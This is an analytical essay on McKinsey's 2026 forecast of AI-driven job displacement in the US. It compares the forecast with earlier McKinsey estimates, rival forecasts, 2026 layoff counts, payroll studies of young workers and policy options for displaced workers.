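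Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance was meant to cover temporary income losses, not to move workers out of declining industries. A mail sorter could use up the benefits looking for another mail-sorting job. Longer benefits can also delay a return to work, although that delay is intended when someone is taking a two-year nursing course.

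*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting labor unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions know the work their members do, and the arrangement would give workers a reason to join. But union membership is at a historic low, so unions would have to build services for millions of people in industries where they have little presence.

Whether to reserve help for people displaced by AI is a harder question. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against it, using the example of radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist anymore, but the job is now more popular than ever. A subsidy for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it. Leibenluft also favors making most assistance universal, with extra help for groups that suffer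 unusual harm, because the effort to exclude the "wrong" people from trade assistance kept it from many who qualified. It would be difficult to prove that a clerk lost her job because of AI and not because of a lost contract.

According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, help works better before a layoff than after it. But early training requires deciding which occupations are in danger, while income support can wait until someone loses a job. The safest place to start training would be in occupations such as mail sorting, where employment is already falling and an error in McKinsey's forecast would do the least damage.

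## Earlier forecasts, rival forecasts and the job market of 2026

Since 2017, McKinsey has published four estimates of how many Americans may need to change occupations. The latest is the lowest, although it assumes by far the most automation.

### Four estimates in nine years

| Report | Period | Workers who may need to move | Average per year | Work hours automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2016–2030 | 16 million, or 54 million with the fastest adoption | 1.1 million, or 3.9 million | 23% at the midpoint |
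| 2021 | 2018–2030 | 17 million | 1.4 million | 2017 midpoint, with some acceleration |
| 2023 | 2022–2030 | 12 million | 1.5 million | 30% |
| 2026 | 2025–2035 | 11 million (range 6 to 16 million) | 1.1 million | About 55%, by the earlier inference |

The 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute counted only moves between 58 categories of work, so counting moves between individual occupations would have produced a higher number. Its range also left out the slowest scenario, in which fewer than 10 million workers worldwide would have to change category. With that scenario included, the share of US workers who would have to change category ranged from almost none to a third.

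In *The future of work after COVID-19* (2021), McKinsey Global Institute estimated that the pandemic would raise the number of US workers who may need new occupations by 28 percent. It expected remote work, online shopping and faster automation to continue after the pandemic.

McKinsey raised its forecast between 2021 and 2023, even though the published figure fell from 17 million to 12 million. *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, the 2023 report, started its count in 2022 and left out the 8.6 million shifts of the previous three years. Adding those shifts to the 12 million gives a total of more than 20 million by 2030, which McKinsey described as almost 25 percent above its earlier estimate.

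The 2026 estimate is a real reduction from the 2023 one, or at least postpones some of the moves to new occupations. Gioino calls the 11 million close to the earlier 12 million, but the newer figure covers ten years and the older one eight. If the 12 million moves were spread evenly, about 7.4 million would fall between 2025 and 2030. That would leave only 3.6 million of the 11 million for the five years after 2030, when automation should be further along.

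The treatment of automated hours changed even more. In 2017 McKinsey counted all of them as displaced and set none aside for augmentation, so its worldwide midpoint of 15 percent of hours equaled 400 million of 2.66 billion workers. By the same rule, 23 percent of an American workforce of 166 million comes to about 38 million jobs, compared with the 2026 figure of 36 million.

The assumed level of automation has more than doubled, but the number of jobs it removes has barely changed because McKinsey now appears to treat about three-fifths of automated hours as augmentation. Under the 2017 rule, the 2026 level of automation would remove 94 million jobs. The new rule is probably more realistic, but the modest total depends heavily on it.

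### How the earlier estimates have held up

McKinsey wrote in 2017 that it did not intend to forecast, and in 2021 that its work was "not meant to provide a forecast", but its scenarios can still be compared with what happened.

McKinsey's broadest conclusion in 2017 was that a growing economy could create enough work to make up for automation. So far it has, as US employment grew by 10.9 percent in the decade to 2025, and Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) puts unemployment at 4 percent. But most of the automation that McKinsey expected by 2030 may still be ahead, so these figures are weak evidence for its conclusion.

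The number of moves is harder to judge. McKinsey's 2023 report implies about 5.7 million occupational shifts from 2016 to 2019, followed by 8.6 million in the pandemic years. The total, more than 14 million in six years, is not far short of what the 2017 and 2021 reports projected by 2030. But many of these shifts came from lockdowns and a hiring boom, so the projected totals could prove right even if automation had little to do with it.

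Americans are probably changing fields more slowly than McKinsey estimated in 2023. That estimate included roughly nine million moves between broad occupational categories by 2030, or 1.1 million a year. In the 2026 report, similar moves averaged 788,000 a year at the height of the pandemic and about 215,000 over the longer run. To be on schedule, Americans would have had to change fields faster after 2022 than they did during the pandemic, even though fewer people were changing employers. The categories differ somewhat between the reports, but the 2023 report used 17 and the 2026 report uses 22, which should make the 2023 count of moves lower, not higher.

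McKinsey has a mixed record of forecasting changes in different types of work. It predicted in all its reports that health care would grow, and health care employers added more than a million jobs in 2023 and 2024 alone. Office support was among the fields people left between 2019 and 2022, as McKinsey had predicted.

Food service employment has so far held up better than McKinsey expected. Its 2021 report said the country could lose 4.3 million jobs in customer service and food service by 2030, according to a summary by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. By 2024 restaurants and bars employed about as many people as before the pandemic, though the forecast could still come true.

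McKinsey has reversed its forecast for transportation. It expected 800,000 additional jobs in its 2021 report and 9 percent growth in its 2023 report, but now lists transportation among the main declining fields. Because that forecast changed from growth to decline in three years, the outlook for any single occupation in 2035 deserves less confidence than the general pattern.

### McKinsey's commercial interest

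McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and reorganizing their staff. A forecast that makes both tasks look urgent is good for its business, which is a reason to read its estimates with some suspicion.

The institute replies that McKinsey's partners pay for its research and that no business or government commissions it. In its 2021 report, the institute adds that it does not aim to promote the interests of McKinsey's clients. Two outside economists, the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides and Laura Tyson of the University of California, Berkeley, guided and reviewed that report.

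This rules out a client buying a convenient result, but the partners still have an interest of their own, because the money they spend on research comes from consulting. McKinsey also publishes the research next to its marketing. On the web page for its November 2025 report on agents and robots, for example, it invites readers to a webinar in which two partners discuss the "hidden value pools leaders are missing" in physical AI.

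A forecast of fast adoption, manageable job losses and a great need for retraining would best suit a consultancy with such an interest, and McKinsey's base case fairly fits that description. Slow adoption would give executives little reason to hire advisers, and mass unemployment would make automation politically risky for them.

The resemblance is not evidence of bias, and McKinsey has also published findings that don't help its sales. For example, it found in its own survey that far fewer companies had cut staff because of AI than had expected to.

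Some parts of the estimate deserve more trust than others. Official projections support the growth in health care, so other forecasts of it matter little. Outside evidence is most valuable on the split between displacement and augmentation, which is McKinsey's own judgment and largely determines the result.

### Forecasts of less and more disruption

The official projections are the mildest of the main forecasts. They show small declines in a few occupational groups and slow growth in the rest. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies AI and employment, is also fairly optimistic. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes his view that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", although he expects AI to affect entry-level jobs.

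The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) cites a projection of 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced jobs worldwide by 2030. That is 1.8 new jobs for each one lost, compared with 1.1 in McKinsey's US estimate. The two are compatible, since the worldwide figures include countries with young and growing populations and cover the effects of trade conflicts and the move to clean energy.

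Optimists often appeal to history. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that the personal computer had created 19.3 million US jobs since 1980 and destroyed 3.5 million. About 90 percent of the net gain was outside the computer industry, in occupations that use computers, such as call center work and financial analysis. The example shows how hard it is to foresee new jobs, but it is less reassuring about AI because call center work is now among the easiest to automate.

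Other forecasts are much more pessimistic. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, feared that this year's graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years even without a recession (quoted in Fairlie and Wu, 2026, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*).

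Amodei's forecast is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's. McKinsey expects most professional work to continue, though much changed, and most of the job losses to fall on low-paid clerks, cashiers and packers. Amodei expects job losses to reach university graduates early in their careers. Much of the disagreement is about whether many people will still be employed to check and direct AI, or only a few senior ones.

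### How much depends on the pace of AI

An unexpected technical advance has led McKinsey to raise an automation forecast by more than a third. Before generative AI, it expected automation to take over 21.5 percent of US work hours by 2030. In 2023 it raised that estimate to 29.5 percent and attributed the whole increase to generative AI.

Forecasters still disagree widely about what comes next. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from people with a strong forecasting record, assuming it happens this century.

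The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something similar about 20 years sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. The panel answered before the autumn's results, so its dates may already be too late. The researcher Ege Erdil's forecast falls between Patel's and the panel's. In a debate that Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

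McKinsey's base case does not require AI of that kind, because its figure of 55 percent of hours is slightly below the share that 2025 technology could already automate. If the panel is right, the main uncertainty until 2035 is how quickly employers adopt existing technology, and the published range is a reasonable guide.

If Patel is right, the range is much too narrow. In the 2023 report, physical work takes up just under 31 percent of working time, so expert-level AI could in principle do most of the other 69 percent. If employers automated 75 percent of all hours by 2035, including some physical work, and the displaced share stayed at its present 38 percent, automation would remove about 49 million jobs. If half of the automated hours were displaced, it would remove 64 million, far more than the 41 million McKinsey expects new demand to add.

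The displaced share would probably rise too. Employers might see less need for a person to make difficult or risky decisions if the software made better ones, although the law could still require a person.

Expert-level AI would also change which pathways are worth taking. Becoming a home health aide would be safer than becoming a project manager as long as robots remain clumsy. Health care and construction would still need people in 2035, but McKinsey's forecast of growth in management would be in doubt.

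### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Through September 2026, employers attributed 120,136 of 573,195 announced cuts to AI.

AI's share of job cuts was still 21 percent after two more months of data. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 cuts through November, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on the same report, attributes 142,393 of them to AI. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160 percent from a year earlier, while total cuts fell 41 percent. AI's share was under 5 percent in the same months of 2025.

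The monthly numbers jump around because a few large companies can dominate them.

| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Anyone who wrote about the trend in October would have concluded that AI layoffs were nearly over. Companies may also take years to make the cuts they announce. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

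These numbers are small next to McKinsey's. At the pace of the first 11 months, employers would attribute about 155,000 job cuts to AI in a full year. In McKinsey's base case, an average of 1.1 million workers a year need a new occupation, and work equivalent to 3.6 million jobs is removed each year. For comparison, more than 5 million people leave or lose a job in a typical month.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that the count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that are never posted and teams that shrink as people leave. The count can also be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that the money for some jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work.

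Workers give a very different picture. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 percent said yes, while 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI and 9 percent reported an AI-related promotion.

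Three percent of the workforce would be around 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 AI-related cuts that Challenger's firm has recorded since 2023. It would also be a faster pace than McKinsey's 1.1 million a year. But fewer than 40 of the people surveyed said yes, and dismissed workers may not know why they were let go. The true number is probably somewhere between 214,218 and 5 million.

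### Which work the cuts affect

McKinsey expects losses in offices, shops and warehouses, and the 2026 layoffs only partly match this. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record for the industry. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", were now citing AI. Insurance employs many people in the routine, easily checked work that McKinsey considers most open to displacement. Cuts in transportation rose by 172 percent to 45,685.

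Retail and warehousing, by contrast, each had 77 percent fewer announced cuts than a year before. Technology companies announced the most cuts, 178,450, although McKinsey expects technical work to grow. These figures are grouped by industry, while McKinsey groups workers by occupation, so billing staff dismissed by a software company would count under technology in the layoff figures and under office work in McKinsey's. The layoff figures also don't measure hiring, and an industry that cuts many jobs may be filling others.

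Economists at Goldman Sachs see AI reducing employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs, according to Lichtenberg. The reduction in customer service is consistent with McKinsey's account, but the other three are evidence against it because they are better-paid work in which McKinsey would expect more augmentation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of an effect on employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked employment by age and occupation using monthly data from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. They found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, after allowing for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of experienced workers in those jobs was stable.

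The researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026 with data through June. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article on the revision, reports that the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent on the measure used there. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from layoffs.

Quasa's *AI's 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026) says the 19 percent gap compares young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations with the level it would have reached by keeping pace with less exposed ones. It is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If both groups had started at 100 and employment in the less exposed jobs had grown to 110, employment in the most exposed ones would be about 89.

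The gap could be a poor measure of AI's effect. It shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and some of it began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. The revised results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers allow for each company's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe the pattern as a correlation.

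Fairlie and Wu found no comparable effect on unemployment. They used the monthly household survey to study recent college graduates in June, July and August 2026. The graduates' unemployment rate was not unusually high for the season, and it had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but it was still not significantly higher than in earlier summers.

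Both results can be true. A graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer may become a sales representative, which lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate effect.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work, not in those where AI augments it. This is the most useful finding for McKinsey's model because it independently supports the distinction on which the 11 million estimate depends, although it doesn't show that 38 percent is the right share.

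The study also fits the historical pattern in which occupations shrink because fewer people enter them, but it fits less well with McKinsey's focus on low-paid workers who already have a job. Software development is one of the exposed occupations, and the people most affected so far are those who would have started a career in it, most of whom McKinsey's 11 million will not include.

The gap does not yet support Amodei's forecast either. If it kept widening by 4 points a year, it would reach about 35 percent in mid-2030, and only in the most exposed occupations. Faster progress in AI could make it widen more quickly.

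### Data centers and the wider job market

The clearest job growth related to AI is in construction. Goldman's economists estimate that employment in the kinds of construction that build data centers has grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the industry's normal trend, up from their estimate of 212,000 in June. Lichtenberg compares this growth with the 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, and concludes that AI's largest measurable effect on hiring so far is through hardware.

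The two numbers measure different things, as Lichtenberg also notes. One is a total of announcements, and the other is an estimate of growth above a trend. Most of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

The building boom matches McKinsey's expectation that AI and infrastructure would increase demand for construction workers. It provides little evidence about the size of the forecast, since 319,000 jobs are less than 1 percent of the 41 million that McKinsey expects from all sources.

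The rest of the job market was weak in late 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Contractors that work on non-residential buildings still added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500.

McKinsey forecasts a net gain of 5 million jobs over ten years. That averages only 42,000 a month, so its scenario would include many months near zero, and a poor month looks worse compared with the recent past than with the forecast. Scripps News also reports that unemployment fell in November even though employers cut jobs. One would expect this if the number of people looking for work were barely growing, as in McKinsey's account of an aging country, but it is only one month and the two figures come from separate surveys.

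The slow market conflicts with the idea of plentiful openings. For someone laid off in November 2026, the main problem may have been that few employers were hiring, rather than a lack of skills or credentials.

Companies are adopting AI faster than they expected. Goldman's tracker, which uses a Census Bureau survey, shows 25 percent of US workplaces using AI, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. But job cuts have been smaller than companies told McKinsey they expected. Together these results mildly support a model in which most automation doesn't reduce staff. However, a workplace counts as using AI even if only one employee writes emails with a chatbot, so AI may be used in only a few percent of work hours.

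### Why one year of data can't test the forecast

As of June, Goldman's economists estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, or 132,000 a year. McKinsey's 36 million would require an average of 3.6 million a year, about 27 times as many. The comparison is loose, because Goldman's figure is a net effect and leaves out robots and older software.

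The forecast could still be right if most of the losses come late. The table shows three ways to reach about 36 million lost jobs in ten years, two of which start from Goldman's 132,000.

| Path | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number every year | 3.6 million | 10.8 million | 18 million | 36 million |
| Rising by 771,000 each year | 0.1 million | 2.7 million | 8.4 million | 36 million |
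| Rising by 69% each year | 0.1 million | 0.7 million | 2.4 million | 36 million |

The 2026 data make the even path very unlikely, but they aren't enough to distinguish the other two paths from each other, or from a future in which losses stay at 132,000 a year and reach only 1.3 million by 2035. On the steepest path, more than 90 percent of the losses would come after 2030. A late rise would not be surprising, because new technologies often spread slowly at first, but it would be surprising to see growth of 69 percent a year for a decade.

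Ordinary economic trouble makes a single year of job data even harder to interpret. In November, employers attributed a third of the job cuts they announced to market and economic conditions, more than they attributed to AI. Inflation had reached 3.8 percent in October. A recession would eliminate many clerical and retail jobs whether or not AI could do them, and a boom could hide displacement for years.

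Forecasts for particular occupations can be tested sooner than the total. McKinsey expects demand for postal mail sorters to fall by more than half by 2035, or nearly 7 percent a year if the decline is steady. Two or three years of official employment counts should show whether jobs are disappearing at close to that rate. Transportation is an even better test, because McKinsey and the Bureau of Labor Statistics disagree about whether it will grow or shrink.
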